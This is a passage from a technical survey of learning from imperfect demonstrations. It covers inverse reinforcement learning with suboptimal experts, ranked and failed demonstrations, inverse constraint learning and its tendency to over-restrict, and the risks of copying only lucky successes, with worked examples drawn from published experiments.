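where D measures how far the model's predictions differ from the person's actual choices, and c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on values. Halving D halves the bound, so a better model of people gives a better guarantee. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates the assumption. In their experiments, though, which included recordings of real people playing a game about landing a spacecraft, small errors in the model led to small errors in the reward.

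This is compatible with the poor results that Chan and colleagues found. The bound allows a large error when the model is badly wrong, and a model that treats a very short-sighted person as merely noisy can be badly wrong.

### What weaker experts rule out

A learner doesn't need a detailed model of someone's errors if it knows how much they worsen that person's overall performance. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, give the example of a racing team that has recordings of professionals, test drivers and beginners. If a professional brakes late into a corner, the learner can infer that braking late is at least as good as braking early, but not how much better it is. If a test driver brakes early, otherwise drives the same way and is never more than half a second slower, then braking early adds at most half a second.

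In the paper's simplest case, rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best expert takes action A₁, and a weaker expert takes A₂. Based on the best expert's behaviour alone, the gap between the two rewards could be anything from 0 to 1. Also knowing that the weaker expert's total loss is at most ξ limits the gap to at most ξ.

The general result takes account of how often the weaker expert makes each mistake. If they reach a situation d times on average (with later visits counting for less) and take the inferior action there with probability π, that action can cost at most

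ξ / (d × π).

With ξ = 0.1 and one visit, an action the expert always takes can lower the return by at most 0.1, while one they take a tenth of the time could lower it by as much as 1. If someone performs well, their frequent mistakes must therefore be minor, though rare ones could be serious.

The weaker expert thus provides the upper limit that was lost when the filter deleted the scratched tables. Without that limit, the learner could assume that every action the best expert avoids is a disaster. But weaker experts add nothing if they behave exactly like the best one, or if the limit on their losses is too loose. Poiani and colleagues proved that adding weaker experts never makes it easier to estimate the full set of rewards that fit, and that it can require many more observations when those experts are erratic.

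In May 2026, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues presented a method for inferring rewards without a best expert in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. The method takes demonstrations from several imperfect people, each with a stated limit on how far they fall short, and keeps only the rewards consistent with all the limits. They proved that it can recover the right rewards if the demonstrators, taken together, come close to the best behaviour. It can also do so when none of them is nearly optimal, provided that between them they cover enough of the situations that distinguish right rewards from wrong ones.

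The researchers tested the second possibility on a grid of 400 squares with 20 hidden shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew one shortcut and otherwise took the ordinary route, so a filter that kept only near-optimal demonstrations would have deleted them all. The researchers scored the truly best behaviour under the inferred reward and measured how far it fell short of the highest possible score. As the number of demonstrators grew from 1 to 20, the shortfall decreased from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, it hardly changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method gives high rewards to whatever people do often, and most of the demonstrators walked past any given shortcut.

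A small language-model experiment gave a similar result. Demonstrators solved arithmetic problems by calling five software tools, but each used only one tool correctly and made dummy calls to the other four. The trained model scored a correct answer above a nearly correct one 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with all five. The maximum entropy method averaged 32.3%, worse than the 50% for a model that gives every answer the same score.

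The main weakness is that someone has to supply the limits. If a developer rates a demonstrator too highly, the method can exclude the true reward. When the right limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking the results. The method also needs an example of much worse behaviour. A reward that values everything equally makes any behaviour optimal, so it always fits. To avoid choosing it, the method searches for the reward under which the demonstrators outperform the bad example by the widest margin.

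### Labelled failures and ranked attempts

Judging that an attempt failed, or that one attempt was better than another, is often easier than judging how bad an error was. In *Donut as I do*, Grollman and Billard (2011) had robots learn from failed human demonstrations by deliberately avoiding what the person had done. Someone had to sort the failures into those that overshot the goal and those that undershot it. The goal lies somewhere between the two groups, much as the choices at three and five minutes set bounds on how bad a scratch was.

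Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse reinforcement learning from failure*, combined failures with successes. Their method extends maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. As before, the learned behaviour must match the average features of the successful demonstrations, but the method now also rewards it for differing from the failed ones. For each feature k, the weight that comes from the failures is

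w_k = z_k / λ,

where z_k is the difference between the learned behaviour and the failures on that feature, and λ keeps the weights small.

Suppose that a delivery robot passes a metre away from pedestrians on its successful trips and within 20 centimetres on its failed ones, always at the same speed. The robot learns from the successes to keep a metre away. This behaviour differs greatly from the failures in distance but not in speed, so the failures add weight only to distance. The algorithm starts with a high λ to learn mainly from the successes, then lowers λ step by step so that the failures count for more.

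In tests on simulated and real-robot data, the method learned faster and generalised better than the version that used only successes, especially when successes were few. Shiarlis and colleagues point out that failures are often available anyway when a person learns by trial and error, and that they can be easier to produce on purpose than successes. Even so, *Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that earlier methods often ignored or filtered out failures because they were hard to combine with successes.

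Rankings contain more information than a label of success or failure, and a learner can use them even if every demonstration is poor. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which trains a neural network to score each moment of a recording so that higher-ranked recordings get higher totals. T-REX learns the scores by comparing short clips from two recordings using the Bradley-Terry formula, then trains a policy to maximise the learned score. If the network identifies what improves between a terrible attempt and a mediocre one, the policy can improve further in the same way and outperform the best demonstration.

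The researchers tested this on eight Atari video games, with 12 recordings of each made by a program at successive stages of learning to play. The policy beat the best recording in seven games. The table shows five of the eight games. "Copying" is a form of behaviour cloning that works from video alone.

| Game | Best demonstration | Copying | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 13 | 221 |
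| Enduro | 84 | 8 | 587 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 150 | 32,346 |
| Pong | −6 | −21 | −2 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 2,167 | 0 |

Some of the gains came even though the learned score predicted the true score poorly. In Q*bert, for example, the policy found a repeatable trick for luring an enemy over the edge. In Pong, the learned score was higher for long games without a clear winner. In Hero, the policy scored no points. With correctly ranked recordings by human novices, T-REX beat the best novice in three games out of five.

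The rankings did not have to be perfect. On a simulated hopping robot, T-REX performed well with up to about 15% of the pairs in the wrong order. Brown and colleagues also paid online workers to compare the Atari recordings, took the most common of six answers and dropped the ties. Only 63 to 88% of the resulting pairs were in the right order, but T-REX still beat the demonstrations in five of the eight games.

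On the simulated robots, the researchers also tried replacing the rankings with the order in which the learning program had made the recordings, assuming that later attempts were better. The results were similar in most cases. Nobody has to label this order, but an archive that keeps only the final, polished attempt loses it. These experiments show little about tradeoffs, however, because an Atari game has a single score. A person who ranks two drives has to weigh speed against safety, and the ranking records only which drive they preferred.

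### Calling something a mistake

All these methods need information that is not in the behaviour, such as a model of the bias, a limit on the losses, a label or a ranking. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this is unavoidable. They model a person as a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's errors. Behaviour reveals only the combination of the two, and for any behaviour and any reward, there is some planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward.

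At least three absurd accounts therefore fit the furniture movers' behaviour perfectly. They may want nothing and act as they do anyway. They may want to do exactly what they are doing at each moment, and never make a mistake. Or they may want the opposite and fail every time. More data cannot rule these out, because the proof assumes that the learner knows what the person would do in every situation.

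Armstrong and Mindermann find that a learner can't identify a person's values by choosing the simplest explanation of their behaviour, when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. The absurd explanations need little more than a description of the behaviour, while a sensible one also has to specify which actions were errors and how large each error was. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the program's length, so a learner can't even use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

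The argument is not a complete proof. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so the result holds only for languages that Armstrong and Mindermann consider reasonable. They use examples to argue that sensible accounts are complicated, such as how hard it is to specify when an irrelevant number will affect the price someone is willing to pay. Another objection is that people infer one another's wishes fairly well in everyday life. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people can do this because they share assumptions about what others are likely to want and which ways of pursuing it are reasonable. They hope that a few of these assumptions, together with enough data, would let a machine do the same.

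Deleting a mistake requires an assumption about how people's choices relate to what they want, made before any learning begins. A developer who deletes the choices of movers who scratched a table to save one minute, on the grounds that they were careless, has already decided that a scratch is worse than a lost minute. The learner will then infer that judgement from the filtered data. Learning from the unfiltered choices also requires an assumption, because the noisy-rational model assumes that people usually choose what they prefer. But a developer can replace a bad model and run the inference again, while deleted choices can't be recovered unless someone kept the original records.

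Asking the movers whether they regret the scratch would help, but their answers may not settle the matter. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments in which people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one side, and others in which people's assessments of their own values changed with the order of the questions.

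## Inferring what is forbidden from safe behaviour alone

Furniture movers will accept a scratch if it saves enough time, but people treat some outcomes more as fixed limits than as trade-offs. A warehouse driver will not enter an aisle with a collapsing floor, however much time it saves. Inverse constraint learning is meant to infer such limits from recordings of someone doing a task safely. The algorithm is also given the reward for the task, such as a reward for arriving quickly. If the person passed up a quicker route, the algorithm searches for a rule that explains why.

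Most of this research uses few or no unsafe recordings. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024) explains that violations are hard to collect in practice because robots usually operate within safe limits. Filtering recordings by conduct also leaves few or no violations in the data, but does so deliberately.

### A game between two algorithms

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, treat the problem as a game. One algorithm, the policy player, looks for the most rewarding behaviour that the current rule allows. The other, the constraint player, proposes the rules. The game runs as follows:

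1. The constraint player starts with some rule, for instance one that forbids nothing.
2. The policy player trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible while breaking the rule no more than the demonstrator does.
3. The constraint player compares all the policies so far with the demonstrations. Apart from a term that stabilises the search, it picks the rule c with the largest average value of J(π, c) − J(π_E, c), where J is the total penalty under that rule, π is a trained policy and π_E is the demonstrator.
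4. The two players repeat steps 2 and 3, and the developer keeps the rule that does best on separate data.

Kim and colleagues proved that, with enough rounds, this yields a policy that earns at least as much reward as the demonstrator and breaks the true rule at most slightly more. But the guarantee covers only the policy's behaviour on that task, so a rule that forbids everything the demonstrator did not do could also satisfy it.

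The game tends to produce that rule. Developers usually add some randomness to a policy's training so that it explores, so the policy will sometimes visit every state it can reach. The constraint player gains by penalising any state that the policy visits and the demonstrator does not, even if the state is safe.

### A warehouse with five aisles

Suppose a warehouse has five equally quick aisles and only aisle 5 is unsafe. A person demonstrates one errand, through aisle 3. With nothing forbidden, the policy uses each aisle on a fifth of its trips. Each candidate rule is scored by the policy's average penalty minus the demonstrator's. A rule that gives one penalty point for entering aisle 5 scores 0.2 − 0 = 0.2. A rule that gives one point for entering aisle 1, 2, 4 or 5 scores 0.8 − 0 = 0.8, so the constraint player chooses it. In the next round, the policy uses only aisle 3, as the demonstrator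 did, and nothing in the data shows that aisles 1, 2 and 4 are safe.

| Recorded trips | Aisles the learner forbids | Forbidden needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| One errand through aisle 3 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 3 |
| Errands through aisles 1, 2 and 3 | 4, 5 | 1 |
| The same errands and a harmless slip into aisle 4 | 5 | 0 |

The later rows assume that the learner rejects any rule that a recorded trip breaks. Errands through aisles 1 and 2 then show the learner that those aisles are allowed, but it still treats aisle 4 as forbidden because no errand requires going there. If a driver once turned into aisle 4 by mistake and drove out unharmed, the recording would show that aisle 4 is allowed too. A filter by conduct would delete the recording as an error, and the robot would keep avoiding a safe aisle.

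Keeping one slip may not be enough in practice. Kim and colleagues represented the rule with a neural network, trained towards a score of 1 for states the policy visited and −1 for states the demonstrator visited. The best-fitting score for a place is

(p − d) / (p + d),

where p and d are the shares of the policy's and the demonstrator's visits that go there. If aisle 4 accounts for 20% of the policy's trips and 2% of the recorded ones, its score is 0.82. With a cut-off of 0.5, which the researchers used when mapping their learned rules, the aisle would stay closed unless it made up more than about 6.7% of the recorded trips. A developer who wants rare slips to count may therefore have to give them extra weight. (That would be unwise if the driver was merely lucky.)

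*Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (2023) notes that a common precaution is to prefer the rule that forbids least. In this warehouse, however, that rule forbids nothing, so it would allow entry to aisle 5 as well.

Excessive caution can also come from judging a whole route at once. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) discusses methods that estimate how likely each step is to be safe and multiply the results. If 99 steps are certainly safe and one has a 5% chance of being safe, the whole route gets 5%, even if that step leads straight back to states the demonstrator visited. Papadopoulos and Vouros's own method values each step separately, so a policy gets credit for returning to those states. They also warn of the opposite danger, that a large enough reward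 can outweigh doubts about a step's safety.

### Many tasks, one limit

Kim and colleagues address this by collecting demonstrations of many tasks that share the same constraint. The policy player trains a separate policy for each task, but the constraint player must choose a single constraint for all of them, from among those that every demonstrator obeys.

They tested their methods on a simulated four-legged robot, with demonstrations from policies trained to obey the true limit. When the learner knew the general form of the rule, one task was enough to learn the limit. After ten rounds, the error in the learned limit was 0.006 for a speed limit of 0.75, and zero to three decimal places for a boundary on the robot's position. When the demonstrator's actions included random noise, the method no longer recovered the exact limit, but the learned policy was as safe as the demonstrator and earned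 more reward.

A maze with ten tasks that had different goals was harder. The robot could pass through the walls but received a penalty for each step inside one. A network trained on one task learned walls that did not exist and would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten separate networks and combining their outputs also failed, whether the researchers took the average or the maximum. The maximum is especially cautious because it closes any place that even one network marks as forbidden. A single network trained on all ten tasks recovered most of the maze, and the policies matched the demonstrators' reward and safety after one round.

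To recover a rule exactly, the learner needs as many different optimal demonstrators as there are combinations of state and action. In a warehouse with 100 positions and four possible moves, it would need 400. No demonstrator's behaviour can be a mixture of the others', and each must be able to earn a higher reward if the limit were removed.

A weaker guarantee needs less variety. If future tasks resemble the recorded ones, the learned rule will on average lead to policies about as safe and rewarding as the demonstrators. The number of tasks required is proportional to

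log(N / δ) × (2T)² / ε²,

where N is the number of candidate rules, T is the length of a task, ε is the tolerated error and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Halving the tolerated error therefore takes four times as many tasks. Because the guarantee concerns averages, it allows the robot to avoid aisle 4 needlessly as long as few errands require it.

### What safe demonstrations cannot distinguish

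Even a large and varied set of safe demonstrations cannot show exactly which states are forbidden. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes states in which failure has happened from the larger set in which it has become inevitable. Suppose a car is heading for a tree at 10 metres per second and can avoid it only by braking, at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 10 metres to stop, so no safe recording shows it at that speed 8 metres from the tree. The best behaviour is the same whether the rule forbids hitting the tree or entering the zone where a collision is inevitable.

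The difference matters when another vehicle follows the rule. A car with brakes twice as strong needs only 5 metres to stop and would be too cautious, while a lorry that needs 20 metres would not be cautious enough. Near-misses would help locate the edge of the zone, because the driver was close to it but could still escape. Finding the tree itself would take a collision or some other source of information.

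Qadri and colleagues also proved that an ideal version of the two-player game recovers exactly this zone. The proof assumes a demonstrator who favours rewarding actions but acts somewhat randomly, and so sometimes visits the other safe states. A filter that keeps only the tidiest trips removes this variety.

### Learning limits without unsafe data

The best argument that developers can do without recorded mistakes is that a learner can work out some of the forbidden behaviour from safe demonstrations. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) reason that if a demonstrator is optimal, every more efficient way of doing the task must break a rule. In their test on a grid of 25 squares, four safe demonstrations left 256 possible sets of forbidden squares. When the learner also used the more efficient routes that the demonstrators had not taken, only three sets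 remained.

The method depends heavily on the demonstrator being close to optimal. Suppose the errand now takes 60 seconds through aisle 3, 57 through aisle 4, 40 through aisle 5 and 70 through aisles 1 and 2. An optimal driver who chose aisle 3 must have been avoiding aisles 4 and 5, and the choice reveals nothing about the slower aisles. But a real driver might take aisle 3 out of habit, even if aisle 4 is allowed and three seconds faster. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, describe a similar problem in training safety filters, which override a robot's controller when its next move would be dangerous. The learned limit becomes too cautious if the demonstrator departs from the controller the method assumes, in situations where following that controller would be safe.

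Chou and colleagues allowed for imperfect choices when they used recordings of people steering a simulated car. They treated a route as certainly unsafe if it improved on the person's by more than 10%, and reduced the probability steadily to zero as the improvement shrank. The human demonstrations produced the largest errors of any of their experiments, which they had expected because some routes would be wrongly labelled. On their scale, aisle 5 is certainly unsafe and aisle 4 has a 50% probability of being unsafe. A recording of the harmless slip would provide the missing evidence.

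Another difficulty is that a forbidden route may be unsafe at only one point. The method in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) therefore leaves the states on such a route unlabelled at first, then selects the most reliably unsafe ones.

*Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, October 2026) extended the approach to robots whose physics the learner does not know. The method first trains a model of the robot's motion on safe demonstrations. It then uses the model to simulate random variations on short stretches of those demonstrations, and treats a variation as forbidden if the model predicts that it would earn more reward than the original. Training also uses the mathematical conditions that an optimal demonstrator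 must satisfy. Under these conditions, a demonstrator passes up an improvement only where a limit prevents it, which helps to locate the boundary between safe and forbidden behaviour.

The new method learned the limits from safe data alone. In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the learned and true forbidden areas averaged 0.707, where 1 is perfect. An earlier method, ICSDICE, scored 0.425 even though it also had data that could include violations. On five simulated robots, the new method reduced violations by 34.6 to 96.8% compared with ICSDICE. However, the researchers also used the data that could include violations to train the policies they tested.

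Zhang and colleagues also measured over-caution directly. They took recordings from imperfect policies and calculated what percentage of the movements each learned limit would allow.

| Simulated robot and limit | True limit | Simulated variations only | Optimality conditions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed | 77.4 | 0 | 99.2 | 68.1 |
| Ant, joint movement | 63.2 | 0 | 89.0 | 52.8 |
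| Hopper, foot angle | 45.3 | 0 | 58.6 | 24.1 |
| Cheetah, position | 51.2 | 0 | 39.4 | 36.0 |
| Walker, speed | 25.9 | 0 | 69.2 | 20.3 |

Training on simulated variations alone produced a limit that forbade everything. The cheetah robot then committed no violations, but its reward was −3. With the full method, its reward was 2,338, and it broke the limit on about 54 steps in 1,000. A developer who counted only violations would have preferred the first version, even though it failed at its task. The full method was much better balanced, but the limit it learned was still stricter than the true one on all five robots.

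These demonstrators were computer-generated and close to optimal, and the method also needs to know the task's reward. A simpler version of the method had to learn from one demonstration how far back a robot could safely go, where the true limit was −3. It estimated −2.98 for the cheetah and −2.05 for the ant. The ant estimate wrongly excluded almost one unit of safe ground, and Zhang and colleagues connect this error with demonstrations that fitted the optimality conditions less well.

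### Asking for demonstrations near the limit

A learner can also request the demonstrations it lacks. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025), the learner estimates the boundary and its own uncertainty at each point. It finds an uncertain point on the boundary and chooses a start and a goal so that the shortest safe path between them should touch that point. The demonstrator supplies the path, and the learner updates its estimate.

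For a simulated wheeled robot with three different sets of obstacles, the learner classified 99.56 to 100% of sampled points correctly. With randomly chosen starts and goals, accuracy fell to 94.92 to 99.12%, and the extra errors were mostly near the obstacles' edges. For a simulated drone, accuracy was 99.19%, falling to 94.23% with random starts and goals. Demonstrations that pass close to a limit are therefore especially informative, even when all of them are safe, and a conduct filter that removed them would delete the most useful data.

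Qiu and colleagues assume that the learner knows how the robot moves and that the demonstrator takes a locally shortest path. In the simulations, an optimisation program could touch the boundary exactly. A person would probably leave some room, and a learner that mistook a 30-centimetre margin for part of the obstacle would represent the obstacle as 30 centimetres wider than it is. People's caution affects explicit labels too. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that a person may stop a robot earlier than needed to prevent a collision, so the region the robot learns to avoid will reflect how cautious that person is.

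### Adding recorded failures

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, tested whether training on recorded collisions makes a robot safer. A policy trained only on successful trips collided in 12.33% of simulated trials. When the collisions were added and treated like the successes, the rate was 14.80%, although a difference this small could be due to chance. They then used the collisions only to train the part of the system that estimates how promising a situation is, and trained the policy on successes. They report that this consistently reduced collisions without lowering the success rate.

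The experiment did not measure over-caution directly. The nearest measure is the share of trials in which the robot ran out of time, which could happen if it treated a safe gap as dangerous. This share was 4.40% both with successes alone and with the simple mixture. Collisions show where danger lies, while near-misses show how close a robot can safely go.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of deleting near-misses. The over-caution in the warehouse follows from how the learner chooses its rule, but nobody has measured how large the effect is in real recordings. Researchers could test for it fairly easily in a simulator, where the true limit is known. They could replace only the near-misses in a set of demonstrations with the same number of ordinary trips, then compare how much safe ground the learner forbids with the original and altered sets.

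## Copying only successes when luck affects outcomes

A learner that sees only safe behaviour tends to become too cautious. Filtering by outcome can instead make it reckless, because the filter removes the cases where a risk ended badly and keeps those where the same risk turned out well.

### A gamble that always wins in the kept data

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example with three actions. The safe action always scores 1. A small gamble scores 1 half the time and loses 6 otherwise, averaging −2.5. A large gamble averages −5 and never scores exactly 1. Suppose a player chooses actions at random for 300 episodes, and a developer keeps only the episodes that scored 1.

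| Action | Episodes recorded | Average payoff | Episodes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Small gamble | 100 | −2.5 | 50 |
| Large gamble | 100 | −5 | 0 |

A learner that copies the 150 kept episodes will gamble a third of the time. Its average payoff will be

(1/3) × (−2.5) + (2/3) × 1 = −0.17,

although the safe action would have paid 1 every time. More recordings would not help, because the proportions would stay the same. In the kept data, the small gamble always wins. Managers who study only surviving firms have a similar problem.

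The filter helped somewhat here, since copying all 300 episodes would have averaged about −2.2. The learner gambles more than the best policy but less than the player did. A stricter filter can make the learner's behaviour worse than the recorded behaviour.

### Expecting other drivers to cooperate

Paster and colleagues wrote about return-conditioned models, the best known of which is the Decision Transformer. These models train on all the episodes, with each episode's total reward, or return, as an extra input. When a developer then asks for a high return, the model imitates the recorded episodes that achieved it. This has much the same effect as filtering out the failures, even though they are still in the training data.

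*Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) tested this on a simulated car following another car. Half the time the lead car braked hard at the last possible moment, and otherwise it sped up. The follower could not tell in advance which it would do. The follower earned points for distance and lost 100 for a crash. The training data came from driving programs that ranged from cautious to aggressive, some of which crashed.

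| Method | Trips without a crash | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Copying all the driving | 100% | 58.0 |
| Asking for the highest recorded return | 50% | 28.5 |
| Asking for the best program's average return | 100% | 68.9 |
| Asking for a return tuned by hand | 100% | 73.4 |
| Planning for the worst likely response | 100% | 78.5 |

The model that aimed for the highest return crashed every time the car in front braked. In the best recorded trips, that car had sped up, so the model drove as if it always would. The model that aimed for the average return never crashed, but it held back even when the road cleared. The researchers' own method learns separate models of the following car's options and of how other traffic might respond, then picks the option with the best worst case.

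The effect was weaker in more realistic simulations. In one town with dense traffic, models that aimed for the highest return completed 92.0% of routes, compared with 95.3% for models that simply copied, but results varied too much between training runs for the difference to mean much. On a more complex set of routes, models that aimed for the highest return did better, with 1.7 collisions per kilometre compared with 4.6 for copying. This may be because a single autopilot produced the recordings, so the highest returns depended less on unusual risk-taking.

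### Judging a choice by its average result

Paster and colleagues' remedy, ESPER, labels each episode with the average return of similar behaviour instead of its own return. It works in three stages:

1. A neural network sorts the episodes into groups. The group has to help predict the player's actions, but the training penalises any grouping that also helps predict how the environment responded. A group of "gambles that won" would reveal the response, so winning and losing gambles have to go together.
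2. A second network estimates the average return of each group.
3. The policy trains on all the episodes with these averages as labels.

In the gambling game, every small gamble now has the label −2.5, whether it won or lost, and only the safe action has the label 1. When the developer asks for a return of 1, the policy always takes the safe action. In the experiment, it averaged a return of 1.0, while the Decision Transformer averaged −0.02.

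The researchers also tested ESPER on a version of 2048, a puzzle game in which new tiles appear at random. ESPER won about 81% of games, compared with 57% for the Decision Transformer. The Decision Transformer did no better with 5 million recorded steps than with 250,000. In Connect Four, luck came from an opponent who sometimes failed to block the rightmost column. Half of the recorded games came from a player who stacked pieces there, hoping the opponent would not block them. On a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, ESPER averaged 0.99 and the Decision Transformer 0.80.

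ESPER needs a fairly good model of how the environment behaves, and its training can be sensitive to the settings. It also needs data from failures, because the average result of a gamble can't be calculated from its wins alone. Labeling each episode only by how it ended isn't enough either, because a lucky gamble then gets the same credit as a sound choice. *ACT* (2023) describes the Decision Transformer's error as "blind optimism" about the environment and replaces the return with each action's estimated advantage. Physical Intelligence's labels for robot practice are based on this kind of score.

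### A guarantee for copying successes

Despite these failures, there is a mathematical guarantee for filtering by outcome. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, proved that exact imitation of successful episodes never lowers the success rate. In each situation, the new policy follows a simple rule:

new probability of an action = old probability × (success rate of that action / average success rate).

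Copying only successes makes actions that succeed more often than average more common, and the rest rarer. This holds even when luck affects outcomes. For the same number of attempts, a gamble that works half the time appears among the successes half as often as an action that always works.

According to Russo, exact imitation of successes can fail only by changing the policy too little. In his example, two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. The original policy takes each equally often, so it succeeds 50% of the time. Among its successes, 49.5% used the first action and 50.5% the second, so a policy that imitates them chooses the actions in those proportions. Its success rate is 0.495² + 0.505², or 50.005%. Always taking the better action would give 50.5%, so filtering for successes achieves only 1% of the possible improvement.

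For a single decision, the relative improvement is exactly

(standard deviation of the success rates / average success rate)²,

where each action counts in proportion to how often the original policy takes it. In the example this is (0.005/0.5)², or 0.0001. If the two actions succeeded 10% and 90% of the time, it would be (0.4/0.5)², or 0.64, and the success rate would rise from 50% to 82%. In a task with several steps, the improvement from any situation is at least as large as this formula gives for that situation.

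The same quantity also measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one, so a developer can compare the two policies on the successful episodes to estimate whether the filter achieved anything, without running new trials. But the guarantee assumes perfect imitation, and a model trained on a few hundred episodes may fall well short of that.

### When "success" is a substitute for the real goal

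Russo's theorem and the gambling example are compatible. If success means being paid 1, the filter raised the success rate from 50% to 83%, as the theorem requires. But this definition treats a loss of 6 like any other failure, and the player presumably cares about the size of the loss.

When payoffs vary in size, Russo shows how to define success so that the guarantee still covers the average payoff. The developer rescales the payoffs to run from 0 to 1, then randomly labels each episode a success or failure, with the chance of success equal to its rescaled payoff. An episode with a payoff of 0.7, for example, has a 70% chance of counting as a success. The success rate then equals the average rescaled payoff.

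In practice, developers more often set a threshold and count everything above it as a success. In a small example from Villaflor and colleagues, a gamble yields 10 or −10 with equal probability, and a safer action yields 6 or 4. The two actions appear equally often in the records. The table gives the results of exact imitation under different definitions of success.

| What counts as success | How often the learner gambles | Average payoff |
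|---|---|---|
| Everything (no filter) | 50% | 2.5 |
| Lots drawn in proportion to payoff | 40% | 3.0 |
| Any payoff above 0 | 33% | 3.3 |
| Any payoff above 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| Only a payoff of 10 | 100% | 0 |

A modest threshold works better than drawing lots because it separates the two actions more sharply. A threshold of 5 doesn't help, and the highest threshold makes the learner do worse than copying everything would, because only the gamble can return 10 and the filter therefore favors the action with more variable outcomes.

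Russo found the same pattern with 100 options. Ninety-nine paid 0.5 on average, with most individual payoffs close to 0 or 1, and the other reliably paid about 0.9. The original policy chose at random. Over a range of moderate to high success thresholds, copying the successes raised the average payoff much more than drawing lots did, but when the threshold was too high, copying lowered the average.

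The reversal appears with a volatile option from the middle of Russo's range. With a threshold of 0.8, the reliable option succeeds about 92% of the time and the volatile one about 30%. With a threshold of 0.99, they succeed about 1.5% and 6% of the time. If all 99 volatile options were like this one, the reliable option's share of choices would go from 1% to about 3% under the lower threshold, or to about 0.2% under the higher one. A developer who keeps only the very best episodes to be strict about quality may therefore be selecting the options with the most variable results.

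### Where luck enters

The danger depends on whether the same action in the same situation always has the same result. A language model's answer consists only of the words it chooses, so if it repeats an answer that a correct grader accepted for the same question, the grader will accept it again. Copying successful answers therefore doesn't teach the model actions that succeeded only through luck in the environment. Russo's analysis also shows that in this case, a model that closely imitates the successes will have a success rate close to that of a model that imitates them exactly.

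When outcomes depend partly on chance, successful episodes reflect both good actions and good luck, and a learner that copies the actions "cannot re-create the luck", as Russo puts it. Paster and colleagues give driving and conversation as examples. A driver who pulls out into a small gap relies on someone else to brake. A chatbot's blunt joke may please one user and offend the next, so keeping only the conversations that went well would make such jokes look safer than they are. Luck also plays some part when agents run experiments or use changing websites, and Gao and colleagues had to filter on conduct to remove careless runs that had succeeded by chance.

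Text generation is safe from this problem only if the grader is right. If a tired rater accepts a bad answer, that answer has succeeded by luck. A flawed method can also reach the right answer by coincidence. The answer will be right every time the model repeats it, but the method may fail on a different question.

Even a little luck can do a lot of harm if the target is too high. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, proved that the gap between the return a developer asks for and the average return the policy achieves is at most

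ε × (1/α + 2) × H².

Here ε is the largest chance that a step has an unusual result, α is the share of recorded episodes that reached the requested return, and H is the number of steps. The bound is loose when α is small. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.99, and another gives 1 once in a hundred attempts and 0 otherwise. If both actions are recorded equally often, only one episode in 200 reaches a return of 1, always by luck. A model asked for a return of 1 will always take the second action and average 0.01.

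There is limited, indirect evidence that moderate luck does little harm in practice. *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) describes adding random disturbances to the movements of simulated robots, but only when testing the trained models. With good training data and moderate disturbances, the Decision Transformer's performance fell about as much as that of CQL, a method that estimates the value of each action. With worse data and stronger disturbances, CQL held up better. Because the disturbances had not helped any training episodes succeed, the experiment is weak evidence about the effects of copying lucky successes.

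Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*, proved that several methods of this type come close to the best behaviour when the environment is nearly deterministic. When it isn't, a tiny change in the environment can abruptly alter how well the learned policy performs.

### Repeating the filter

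One round of filtering may leave a lot of room for improvement, as Russo's two-action example shows. In repeated filtering, each new policy makes fresh attempts, and the next policy copies the successes among them. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) proves that this process eventually reaches the best possible policy for a broad class of problems.

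Another example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues shows how much repetition can matter. One action works 99% of the time, but the recorded policy takes it in only 1% of episodes. In the rest, it takes an action that works 1% of the time, so it succeeds in about 2% of episodes overall. After one round of exactly imitating the successful episodes, the policy takes each action half the time and succeeds 50% of the time. A second round would raise this to 98%.

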